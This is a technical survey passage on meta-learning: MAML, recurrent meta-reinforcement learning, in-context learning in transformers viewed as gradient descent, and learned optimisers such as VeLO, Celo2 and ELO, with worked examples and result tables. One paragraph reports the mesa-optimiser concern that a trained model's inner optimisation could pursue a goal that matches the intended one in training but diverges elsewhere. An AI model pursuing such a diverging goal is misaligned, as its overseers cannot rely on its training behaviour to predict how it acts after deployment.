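meta-gradient = E[ (I − ηH)·∇L(θ′ ; τ) ]
```

The last line follows from the chain rule. A small change in φ changes θ′ by I − ηH times that change, where H is the Hessian of the inner loss at φ. Joint training instead minimises the average of L(φ ; τ), the loss before any adaptation.

Two tasks with a single weight θ show how learned starting weights differ from joint training. Task A has curvature 1 and its minimum at 0, so its loss is θ²/2. Task B has curvature 4 and its minimum at 1, so its loss is 2(θ − 1)². With step size η = 0.2, one gradient step from a starting weight φ leaves 80% of the distance to the minimum on task A and 20% on task B. The losses after the step are 0.32φ² and 0.08(φ − 1)², and their sum is lowest where 0.64φ + 0.16(φ − 1) = 0, at φ = 0.2. Joint training minimises the summed loss before the step,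 so it solves φ + 4(φ − 1) = 0 and starts at 0.8.

| Method | Start | Average loss before the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.104 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.050 |
| MAML | 0.2 | 0.650 | 0.032 |

Joint training puts the start near the minimum of task B, where errors raise the loss most. MAML puts it near the minimum of task A, because gradient descent corrects most of the error on task B but is slow on task A. The MAML start is three times worse than the joint-training start before learning and three times better afterwards. The best start, like the best learning rate, depends on the number of inner steps, and with two steps it would be about 0.015.

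First-order MAML leaves out the factor I − ηH, which saves the extra backward pass. Leaving it out makes a clear difference in the example, but Finn and colleagues found almost no difference in real networks. They tested both versions on MiniImageNet, a set of small photographs, where each task is to tell apart five categories that the network has never seen. With five labelled images per category, full MAML reached 63.1% accuracy and the first-order version 63.2%. With one image per category, the figures were 48.7% and 48.1%. Finn and colleagues suggest that networks of this type are almost linear over short distances, which makes H small.

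Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning reached only 28.9% with one image, where guessing gives 20%. An experiment with sine waves helps explain why. Finn and colleagues trained a small network to fit waves of varying height and phase from a few points each. A network pretrained on all the waves at once had been trained on conflicting answers for the same input, and could not adapt to a new wave from so few points. A network trained with MAML could reconstruct a whole wave from five points, even when all five lay in one half of it. It also kept improving over further steps, although the outer loop had optimised it for only one step.

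### Feature reuse

MAML could work because its starting weights can adapt quickly to a new task, or because they already compute features that suit every task. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested these explanations by freezing layers. They trained with MAML as usual, then let the inner loop change only the last layer on the test tasks. That layer has to change because its first output might mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. Accuracy on MiniImageNet fell only slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3% with one image per category and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. Comparing activations before and after the inner loop also pointed to feature reuse, with similarity scores above 0.9 for the layers frozen in the first experiment and below 0.5 for the last layer.

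Raghu and colleagues then removed the inner loop for all earlier layers during meta-training too. Their simplified method, ANIL, roughly matched MAML on image tasks and simulated robots, and each training iteration was 1.7 times as fast. So in these benchmarks most of MAML's gain came from good features, which pretraining is also supposed to supply. Features from ordinary multitask training did worse than random ones, so the task structure of the outer loop still mattered.

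These benchmarks use test tasks that closely resemble the training tasks, which favours reusing features. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites BOIL, a variant that adapts the earlier layers and freezes the last, the opposite of ANIL. BOIL outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the test images come from a different dataset. Reusing features is probably the easiest solution when the tasks are alike but a poorer one for meta-generalisation.

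### Recurrent networks that learn in their activations

MAML keeps gradient descent as the inner learner. The recurrent networks that Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell meta-trained in 2001 learned without it, with their weights fixed after meta-training. The horizon, the number of examples per function in meta-training, also affected how these networks learned. For one family of functions, a network meta-trained on 64 examples per function learned a new function in about 10 examples, while one meta-trained on 1,000 needed about 50 but ended up more accurate. Early mistakes make up more of the total loss when the horizon is short, so short horizons favour fast learning.

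Reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions and receives rewards instead of right answers, adds the problem of exploration. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, optimised an agent's whole learning process. Their recurrent network receives the current state, its last action, the reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. Its activations carry over between episodes of the same task and reset when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the outer loop, adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over all the episodes of a task, so exploring in the first episode is worthwhile if it leads to higher rewards later. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed the same idea independently and described the result as two separate algorithms, one that trains the weights and one that runs in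 the activations.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown payout rates. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, it earned 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classical strategy that is optimal for a closely related version of the problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 439, against 464 for the index. To find the cause, they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and it matched the index. The network could therefore represent a good enough algorithm, but training in the outer loop had not produced it over the longer horizon.

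### Why these networks overfit their training tasks

Alver and Precup (2021) propose in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* that the activations of such an agent represent a belief about which of the known tasks it is facing. On this view, learning means narrowing down the possible tasks, much as the network in 2001 looked up true-or-false functions by a binary code.

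Suppose every meta-training task has two slot machines, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and only their positions vary. The best learner needs to remember only the odds that the left machine is the good one. A payout on the left multiplies these odds by nine and a failure there divides them by nine, with the effects reversed for the right machine. The learner always plays the machine that the odds favour. If the machines instead pay out 60% and 90% of the time and the learner starts on the worse one, payouts will tend to outnumber failures, so the odds will tend to shift towards that machine. In a third of such runs, the learner never tries the other machine. It is optimal on its training tasks but fails here because it updates the odds as if the new task were one of them.

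Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, attribute RL²'s weaknesses to its architecture, because a sequence model processes raw experience and has no general-purpose component that would keep improving on any task. They added one by running a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm on each task and feeding its estimates of each action's value into the network. The combined agent earned more long-run reward than RL², needed far less meta-training and did better on unfamiliar tasks.

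A different remedy is to train on too many tasks to memorise. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, generated tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. A transformer received images and labels one after another and had to predict each label before seeing it. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them and learned nothing from the examples in the sequence. With more, it used the examples to recognise which training task it was in. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model, its accuracy also rose over the sequence on tasks it had not been trained on, including tasks made from pictures of clothing.

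After 99 examples of the clothing pictures, the transformer classified the next one correctly 62% of the time. SGD reached 51%, though it took only one step per image, which put it at a disadvantage. An LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Hochreiter and colleagues had used, reached 28%. VSML, which shares one small recurrent network across all weights, reached 68%. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to its small memory, whereas a transformer keeps activations for every example it has read. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories, the transformer got only 19%.

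### In-context learning in transformers

Large language models also learn in their activations. If a prompt lists a few French words with their English translations and ends with another French word, a model such as GPT-3 will often translate that word, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is hard to tell from such a prompt whether the model has learned anything or merely recognised a task from its training.

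Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, settled this for a simple case. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on prompts that each contained examples of a different random linear function of 20 numbers. Its normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the optimal method here, reaches zero error after 20. The model had seen 32 million functions in training, but answering with the closest of them would have given an error of about 0.2, so it must have computed an answer from the prompt. The paper's transformers also learned small decision trees from 100 examples, which standard tree-fitting methods could not do.

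von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how the layers of a transformer could do this. In an attention layer, each position in the input has a query, which the layer compares with the key of every other position. It then adds up the other positions' values, weighted by how well key and query match. Standard transformers pass the matches through a function called softmax, which von Oswald and colleagues left out.

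Take a model that predicts w·x, with w starting at 0, and two examples, x = 1 with answer 2 and x = 2 with answer 4. The loss is half the average squared error, so its gradient at w = 0 is −(1·2 + 2·4)/2 = −5. A step with η = 0.4 gives w = 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. The attention layer gets the same result without computing w. Its query is 3, its keys are 1 and 2, and its values are the answers 2 and 4. The matches are 3 and 6, the weighted sum is 3·2 + 6·4 = 30, and multiplying by η/2 = 0.2 gives 6. In general:

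```
prediction = (η/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)
```

This is one step of gradient descent and also one layer of linear attention. For a second step, the layer must also replace each answer with the remaining error. With η = 0.2, the first layer predicts 3 for the query and leaves errors of 1 and 2 on the examples. The second layer adds 0.1 × (3·1 + 6·2) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5, the same as two steps of gradient descent. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proves that a transformer can also compute such a step on a single example in a constant number of layers, by a more complicated method.

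### Whether trained transformers use gradient descent

Training does not necessarily produce a transformer that runs gradient descent, even if a transformer could do so. There is strong evidence that it does for a single linear attention layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on regression tasks and found that, after a rescaling, its weights matched those they had constructed to perform gradient descent. Averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a supporting theoretical result by Ahn and colleagues, who showed that the best possible weights for a simplified layer carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient by different amounts in different directions.

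Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant, GD++, that also shrinks the inputs in the directions where they vary most, which evens out the curvature. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which relies on curvature throughout. This is plausible because plain gradient descent can need many layers. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) points out that the number is proportional to the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature. At a ratio of 100, a step size that is safe for the steepest direction removes 1% of the error in the flattest one per step, so cutting that error to a hundredth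 takes about 460 steps. Both accounts hold that the transformer optimises a loss on its examples, but they disagree about which method it uses.

Accurate predictions alone cannot show how a transformer computes its answers. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, least squares gives the same answer as Bayesian inference that starts from the known distribution of functions. According to work cited in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), prompts designed to cause errors in one transformer mostly do not cause them in a classical algorithm or in another transformer that started from different random weights. Models with similar accuracy may therefore compute their answers in different ways.

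Language models are a harder case, since nobody trains them on regression prompts. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, while the matrices in Meta's LLaMA are far denser. This is limited evidence against the equivalence, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that many other weights give the same computation. Changing the order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers depend on the order. SGD and Adam are also sensitive to order if they process examples one at a time, so Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA with these, using ten orderings of eight examples. In-context learning and fine-tuning still responded to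 order differently. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have more recently mostly stopped looking for a single algorithm. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by a limited set of rules, with each symbol drawn at random with probabilities that depended on the one before. Depending on the training conditions, the network either memorised the rules or generalised to new ones, and it relied either on how often each symbol occurred or on how often each pair of symbols occurred in succession. Different circuits produced these four behaviours, using two mechanisms. The switch between memorising and generalising resembles what Kirsch and colleagues had seen with scrambled digits.

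Other explanations are still possible, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) lists the main ones. The model may be doing Bayesian inference over possible tasks. Attention heads called induction heads may find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. A few heads may also carry a compact code for the task, called a function vector. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) proposes a broader theory in which the function vector stores what the model has inferred so far, the layers between attention layers determine which statistic to measure next, and attention averages that statistic over the examples. Such a model can run far richer algorithms than preconditioned gradient descent, but the theory leaves out softmax attention, which real language models use to retrieve specific items.

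Transformers that write out intermediate steps can also do gradient descent in those steps. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the model must output the weights of the linear function instead of a prediction, and it learns to do this by updating an explicit estimate of them over several steps.

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested large models by applying real gradient steps on the text they were reading. If attention already adapts a model as those steps would, the steps should add little. In two Qwen models that include linear attention, the steps improved the loss by under 1% at every learning rate. In two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one, the gain was 8% for one and 17% to 20% for the other. Saka concludes that the linear attention layers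 already perform the adaptation. The comparison is suggestive, but the two kinds of model differ in much more than their attention. Saka also tried to teach models new facts through gradient steps. The models recalled 30% of the facts in conversation, against 80% when the facts were in the prompt, and lost 36 to 38 points on a test of school mathematics.

Language models acquired in-context learning while training only to predict text, so an outer loop can produce a learner without being designed to. Safety researchers call a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process a mesa-optimiser, a term von Oswald and colleagues credit to Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Safety researchers worry that, because the outer loop optimises only the model's behaviour during training, the inner process could pursue a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The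 regression experiments show the inner optimisation but not the mismatch, since their inner and outer losses are both squared errors.

The same ability can be trained on purpose. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, applied the RL² approach to pretrained language models. Their method, ORBIT, gives the model three attempts at the same game, keeps earlier attempts in its context and rewards the total number of successes. They trained on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack, and tested on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind.

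| Success rate on the third attempt (model with 8 billion weights) | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, one attempt at a time | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Mastermind and Wordle both involve guessing a hidden sequence from feedback, so the maze is the cleaner test of meta-generalisation. ORBIT's lead over ordinary training is smaller on the maze. A version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI model. The context window of about 32,000 tokens limited the experiments to three attempts per game, and the model loses what it learns this way once the record of its attempts leaves the window.

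## Neural networks that act as optimisers

A learned optimiser is a small neural network, with meta-parameters φ, that does the job of Adam or Muon. It outputs the change to each weight of the larger network being trained. As in ordinary training, the larger network stores what it learns in its weights.

The network has to run for every weight at every step, so it must be tiny. It must also work on models far larger than any in its meta-training, because the outer loop needs thousands of inner runs, which is only practical with small models. Most work on these optimisers has struggled with this second requirement, called meta-generalisation.

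### The LSTM optimiser

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, started the current line of work. A network that read all the gradients of a model at once would need far too many meta-parameters, so they ran one small LSTM separately on every weight:

```
(uₜ, hₜ₊₁) = m(gₜ, hₜ ; φ)
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + uₜ
```

Here g is the gradient for one weight, u is the change to that weight, and h is the state that the LSTM m stores for it. All weights share the LSTM's parameters φ, so the same optimiser can be applied to a network of any size. Each weight has its own h, so two weights with the same gradient can move differently if their earlier gradients differed. Momentum also stores information about past gradients, but in a simpler form. The LSTM had two layers of 20 units, each with an output and a memory cell, so h takes 80 numbers per weight,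 compared with two for Adam.

The inner runs lasted 100 steps, and the outer loop backpropagated through windows of 20. It minimised the sum of the losses at all steps, since the final loss alone would provide a training signal only in the last window. To avoid second derivatives, it treated each inner gradient as if it did not depend on φ. Adam, a hand-designed optimiser, adjusted φ.

On a network with one hidden layer of 20 units that classified handwritten digits, the LSTM optimiser clearly beat Adam and three other standard optimisers with tuned learning rates. It stayed ahead when the run continued to 200 steps, and also when the network had 40 units or two hidden layers. It failed when Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. They replaced the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, with ReLU, which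 passes positive signals unchanged and blocks negative ones. LSTM optimisers can work with ReLU, however. One that they meta-trained on a ReLU network for colour photographs learned faster than the standard methods, although it needed two LSTMs, one for each type of layer.

*Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports somewhat better transfer for a similar optimiser, RNNprop. After meta-training on a simple sigmoid network, RNNprop matched or beat the standard methods at training an LSTM to continue noisy sine waves. The paper suggests this is because an LSTM also contains sigmoids. If so, this too was transfer between similar tasks.

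### A tiny network for every weight

An optimiser can avoid the LSTM's large memory by keeping a few running averages, as Adam does, and letting a network without memory combine them. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*, built such an optimiser with only 197 meta-parameters. Its network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind, in which each layer feeds the next. The MLP has four units per hidden layer and receives 39 numbers for each weight, which Huang and colleagues list:

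| Inputs for one weight | Count |
|---|---|
| The gradient and the weight's current value | 2 |
| Momentum at three speeds of averaging | 3 |
| The running average of the squared gradient, and its inverse square root | 2 |
| Each momentum divided by the square root of that average | 3 |
| Averages of the squared gradient over the weight's row and column of the matrix, and their inverse square roots | 12 |
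| The gradient and the momenta, rescaled by the row and column averages | 6 |
| The step number, in eleven rescaled forms | 11 |

The fourth row is essentially Adam's step, so the MLP can imitate Adam by passing on that input. The row and column averages, which come from a hand-designed optimiser called Adafactor, take little memory. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix needs 2,000 of these averages at each averaging speed, compared with a million if every weight had its own.

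The MLP returns two numbers, a direction d and a magnitude m, and the optimiser computes:

```
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − λ₁·d·exp(λ₂·m)
```

Both λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed at 0.001. If d = 2 and m = 0, the weight moves by 0.002, and raising m to about 700 doubles that step. The exponential is always positive, so only d determines the sign of the step. The small constants keep the steps small and meta-training stable.

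Metz and colleagues meta-trained this optimiser with persistent evolution strategies (PES). Over 2,000 steps on two small image tasks, learned optimisers reached lower average losses than tuned hand-designed ones. Each learned optimiser was tested on the task it was meta-trained on, so these results measure how good a specialised optimiser can be. The learned optimisers also used more time and memory, and this overhead depends on the model. On a small fully connected network, an older learned optimiser with recurrent networks took over five times as long per step as a hand-designed one. On a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, the optimiser's share of the computation was small because the gradient takes much more computation per weight.

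### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve meta-generalisation through scale, following the example of language modelling. Their optimiser runs an LSTM with 512 units once for each block of weights, such as a weight matrix or a layer's biases. The LSTM generates the weights of a tiny MLP, which updates the block. Because the LSTM runs only once even for a block of a million weights, it adds little computation. Its inputs include averages over the block, the current training loss and the fraction of training completed. The LSTMs for different blocks also share a signal.

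The meta-training tasks were random combinations of model type, dataset, loss function, size and activation function. They included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers. Metz and colleagues estimated the meta-gradient with evolution strategies on complete inner runs, and scaled each task's gradient to the same length so that tasks with large losses did not dominate. The inner runs were short at first and grew longer during meta-training. Meta-training ran on between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks and used around 4,000 TPU-months, roughly ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

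VeLO has no learning rate to tune. It trained all 83 small test models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and about half of them more than four times faster. On over 85% of the models, one run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of a more flexible Adam variant. VeLO learned its own warm-up and decay of the step size, and its step sizes differed between weight matrices by up to six orders of magnitude. Because the outer loop optimised only the final loss, the loss sometimes stalled or rose partway through a run, then fell sharply just before the end.

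This success did not extend to large models. VeLO matched a heavily tuned Adam on most vision transformers, which process images, but fell behind at 650 million parameters. A language model with 100 million parameters often diverged until Metz and colleagues added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At 8 billion parameters VeLO was unstable even with weight decay, and did worse than untuned Adafactor. Metz and colleagues put the limit at about 500 million parameters, and few of the meta-training tasks had even a twentieth of that. VeLO also had trouble with long runs. On a model that predicted properties of crystals, it was far ahead of the baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but did worse than the baseline in runs of 200,000 or more. It also struggled to continue a finished run, and a simulated four-legged robot that it trained with evolution strategies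 learned only to stand still.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent test with even less favourable results. It compared VeLO with hand-designed optimisers at default settings on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. Within the time limit, Adam reached the target for training loss or accuracy on all four tasks, and VeLO on one. VeLO did better on unseen data, reaching three of the four validation targets where Adam reached one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO fitted the training data less completely, which helps when models overfit. They also dispute that VeLO has nothing to tune, since the user must enter the planned number of steps. When they entered 75% of the steps that fit into the time limit, VeLO reached the training target on an advertising task where it had previously failed, but missed the one training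 target it had previously reached.

### Celo

*Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours. It keeps the tiny MLP but replaces VeLO's generated weights with a single set. A small LSTM takes the loss and training progress as input and outputs one number that multiplies every weight's step, much like a learning-rate schedule. The outer loop first meta-trains the MLP, then freezes it and meta-trains the LSTM. When both were trained together, the learned optimiser overfitted the few meta-training tasks.

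They also used task augmentation, a trick from VeLO, to get more variety from few tasks. At the start of each inner run, the program draws a random factor τ, stores every weight divided by τ, and multiplies by τ again whenever the network uses the weight. For example, with τ = 10, the program stores a weight of 0.5 as 0.05. The network's output is unchanged, but if the weight's gradient is 0.2, the stored number's gradient is 2. Adam's first step moves the stored number by the usual 0.001, so the weight that the network uses moves by 0.01. One task can thus imitate many tasks that need different step sizes.

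Celo beat VeLO and 15 tuned hand-designed optimisers on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. But it did not generalise to large models, which its designers later attributed to the learned schedule. This is plausible because the best learning rate depends on the tasks and the length of training.

### Celo2, line by line

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, therefore gave the learning rate back to the user and meta-trained only the MLP. For each weight matrix, the algorithm is:

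```
1   s ← update the running averages with the gradient g
2   F ← inputs for each weight, each kind divided by its RMS
3   Δ ← MLP(F ; φ)
4   Δ ← NS(Δ)
5   Δ ← Δ / RMS(Δ)
6   θ ← θ − η·Δ − η·α·θ
```

Line 1 updates three momenta, one average of the squared gradient, and the row and column averages. Line 2 assembles the MLP's inputs, which are the same as the earlier optimiser's but without the step number. RMS stands for root mean square, the square root of the average of the squares. Dividing each kind of input by its RMS over the matrix keeps the MLP's inputs at a similar size whatever the model.

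Line 3 is the only learned part. The MLP has two hidden layers of eight units and returns one number per weight, the direction d, without the magnitude m. Line 4 applies five rounds of Muon's Newton-Schulz iteration with the same three coefficients, which makes the steps about equally long in all directions. Line 5 divides the result by its RMS, and line 6 updates the weights with a hand-chosen learning rate η and with weight decay of strength α. AdamW updates the biases and the embeddings, the tables that turn words into lists of numbers.

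Suppose a matrix has one row of two weights, and the MLP returns 3 and 4. Their RMS is the square root of (9 + 16)/2, about 3.54, so line 5 gives (0.85, 1.13). If the MLP had returned 6 and 8, the RMS would have been 7.07 and the result the same. Line 4 makes no difference here, because Newton-Schulz changes only the length of a single row, which line 5 then rescales. With η = 0.0002, the weights move by 0.00017 and 0.00023. If the MLP returns numbers a thousand times too large on an unfamiliar model, the error in scale alone therefore does no damage.

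Line 4 matters for larger matrices. For a 2×2 matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, normalising alone gives diagonal entries of 1.94 and 0.49, so one direction still gets a step four times as long as the other. Exact orthogonalisation followed by normalisation gives 1.41 for both.

Moudgil and colleagues also made a simpler version, Celo2-base, that leaves out line 4 and uses the MLP for all weights. They changed one ingredient at a time and trained a language model with 30 million parameters:

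| Change to Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.812 |
| Four hidden units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
| 32 hidden units per layer | 3.869 |
| No task augmentation in meta-training | 4.417 |
| No normalisation of the output | 3.961 |
| Normalisation only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| The MLP also returns a magnitude m | 3.900 |

Task augmentation makes the largest difference. Normalising the output helps only if the outer loop also uses the normalisation, so it probably changes what the MLP learns as well as protecting against bad outputs. A larger network and a second output both made the optimiser worse on this unfamiliar task, although they give it more freedom.

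### Meta-training and tests of Celo2

In each of the simple meta-training tasks, a small MLP classifies images from one of four datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, colour photographs or house numbers), all shrunk to 8×8 pixels. Inner runs last between 100 and 2,000 steps, and PES updates φ every 50 steps. The outer loop minimises the average loss over the inner run. Meta-training takes 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO used roughly 600,000 times as many chip-hours, though on different chips.

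Moudgil and colleagues then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3-style language model, about a million times larger than the meta-training networks. Celo2 remained stable and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW and VeLO. They also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest inner run in meta-training. Celo2 matched VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps and also outperformed AdamW. On three Atari video games, where the gradients come from reinforcement learning and are very noisy, Celo2 did about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

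The most informative comparison is with Muon, on a language model with 124 million parameters. Muon orthogonalises the momentum, while Celo2 orthogonalises the output of its MLP. In one version of the test, the optimisers were otherwise identical, so the difference measures what the learned part contributes. They practically tied, with final validation losses of 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, though Celo2 had a lower loss for most of the run. The default version of Celo2, which takes larger steps in the hidden layers, finished slightly behind Muon at 3.3679. These results suggest that most of Celo2's advantage over AdamW at this size could come from Muon's hand-designed orthogonalisation.

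Celo2's weights and running averages together take about five times as much memory as the weights alone, compared with three times for Adam. Celo2-base takes as long per training step as Adam, and the full version takes about 1.3 times as long because of the orthogonalisation.

### ELO

Huang and colleagues kept the design of Celo2 and changed its meta-training. To give the optimiser more practice on late training steps, ELO stores the state of an earlier inner run in a resume buffer, so that a later run can continue from there.

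After each inner run, the program saves the state from the step with the lowest loss. If the losses were 2.3, 1.5, 0.9, 0.7, 1.1 and 3.0, it saves the state with the loss of 0.7, just before the loss began to rise. The next run starts from the saved state with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise from fresh weights. A resumed run can also save a state, so the runs form long chains. No single run lasted more than 2,000 steps, but meta-training reached inner step 91,221 with a resume probability of 0.9, and step 5,153 with a probability of 0.1. The buffer also saves the running totals that PES needs, so the meta-gradient stays correct on average under the usual assumptions.

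The buffer on its own made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimiser makes large errors at late steps. ELO therefore begins by imitating an expert, a hand-designed optimiser. Call the expert's step E and the learned optimiser's step O. The weights move by a mixture of the two, and the outer loop minimises a mixture of an imitation loss and the ordinary task loss:

```
step           = (1 − α)·E + α·O
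imitation loss = 0.7·(1 − cos(E, O)) + 0.3·| ‖E‖ − ‖O‖ |
meta-loss      = (1 − α)·(imitation loss) + α·(task loss)
```

In these formulas α is a mixing weight, unrelated to weight decay, that rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training. The cosine is 1 when the two steps point the same way. Suppose E is (1, 0) and O is (1, 1). Their cosine is 0.71 and their lengths are 1 and 1.41, so the imitation loss is 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.33. A quarter of the way through meta-training, the weights move by (1, 0.25). By the end the expert has no influence, so the learned optimiser can become better than it. The best expert was Muon for Celo2 and Adam for the older MLP optimiser, which treats each weight separately and so cannot easily copy Muon's operation on a whole matrix.

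Meta-training Celo2 with ELO took under six and a half hours on one GPU, about 24% longer than without it. The tasks were the same four sets of tiny images. Huang and colleagues tested the results on ImageNet, with two kinds of image classifier:

| Validation accuracy on ImageNet | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81% | 74.03% |
| Older MLP optimiser | 65.31% | 32.10% |
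| Older MLP optimiser with ELO | 74.08% | 75.15% |
| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11% | 76.42% |

The older optimiser gained the most, over 40 percentage points on the vision transformer. It has no orthogonalisation, so better meta-training can make up for much of what a simpler design lacks. To reach these accuracies, the learned optimisers needed stronger random distortion of the training images than AdamW did, because they otherwise overfitted.

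Celo2 with ELO reached a lower validation loss than both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. These are the clearest wins for a learned optimiser over Muon, but the result at 124 million parameters is not a pure test of meta-generalisation. Huang and colleagues chose the resume probability of 0.8 based on the loss on that model, so it had already influenced the meta-training. A value of 0.1 did better on an image task closer to meta-training. At 1.3 billion parameters, ELO improved Celo2 substantially, but Muon was still ahead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

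### Recombining past gradients

In October 2026 an optimiser appeared that computes no separate output for each weight. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, divide a model's weights into groups of at most 256. For each group the optimiser stores the latest gradient, the average of the two before it, the average of the four before those, and so on. Six such slots cover 63 steps, and each further slot roughly doubles the span. A small transformer compares statistics of the slots and returns one coefficient α for each. With S for the averages, the update is:

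```
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − Σₕ αₕ·Sₕ
```

The coefficients are positive and add up to a scale between 0 and 2, which the transformer also sets. Suppose three slots hold 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1 for some weight, the relative coefficients are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scale is 1.2. The weight then decreases by 1.2 × (0.10 + 0.12 − 0.02) = 0.24. This is momentum with coefficients that change from step to step and from group to group.

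The transformer has 37,389 meta-parameters, and it can be much larger than an MLP that runs for every weight because it runs only once per group. Choi and colleagues returned to backpropagation through windows of 20 steps to meta-train it on four networks with at most 8,450 parameters, which took 0.87 GPU-hours. The optimiser uses a lot of memory, however, because each slot is as large as the model. A run of 250,000 steps needs 18 slots for full coverage, though six did about as well in most tests.

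The results depend heavily on the baseline. Across 12 small tasks with language, image and graph data, the learned optimiser beat Adam at its default learning rate by an average of 5.3%. After Choi and colleagues tuned the classical optimisers for each task, SGD with momentum came within 1.6 percentage points of that gain, and AdamW beat the learned optimiser on the image task, with 33.5% accuracy against 31.2%. VeLO, which is given a planned step count but no learning rate, reached 35.2% on the same task.

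A larger test used BERT-Base, a model with 110 million parameters that fills in masked words. The learned optimiser and Adam both reached a loss of 7.41. This is weak evidence of meta-generalisation, because probably neither run trained properly. On the same kind of data, BERT-Tiny, with 4 million parameters, had reached 3.46 with the learned optimiser and 3.78 with Adam.

Choi and colleagues' comparison is also one of the few outside tests of Celo2, which did 6% worse on average than default Adam. On the image task it reached only 15.9% accuracy, against 25.4% for Adam. The learning rate may be part of the reason. For the image and graph tasks they used a constant 0.001, the top of the range that Moudgil and colleagues had searched, where Celo2 had tended to do worse than at slightly lower values. But Celo2 also did worse than Adam on both small language models, where Choi and colleagues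 followed the published settings. An optimiser with a hand-set step size still needs tuning on each new task, and so far the strong results for Celo2 come from tests with a tuned learning rate.

### What people still design

All of these optimisers receive their gradients from backpropagation, and people choose the meta-training tasks, the horizon and the loss that the outer loop minimises. The LSTM optimiser received the raw gradient and had to learn its own memory, but the other designs start from averages of gradients that people had already found useful.

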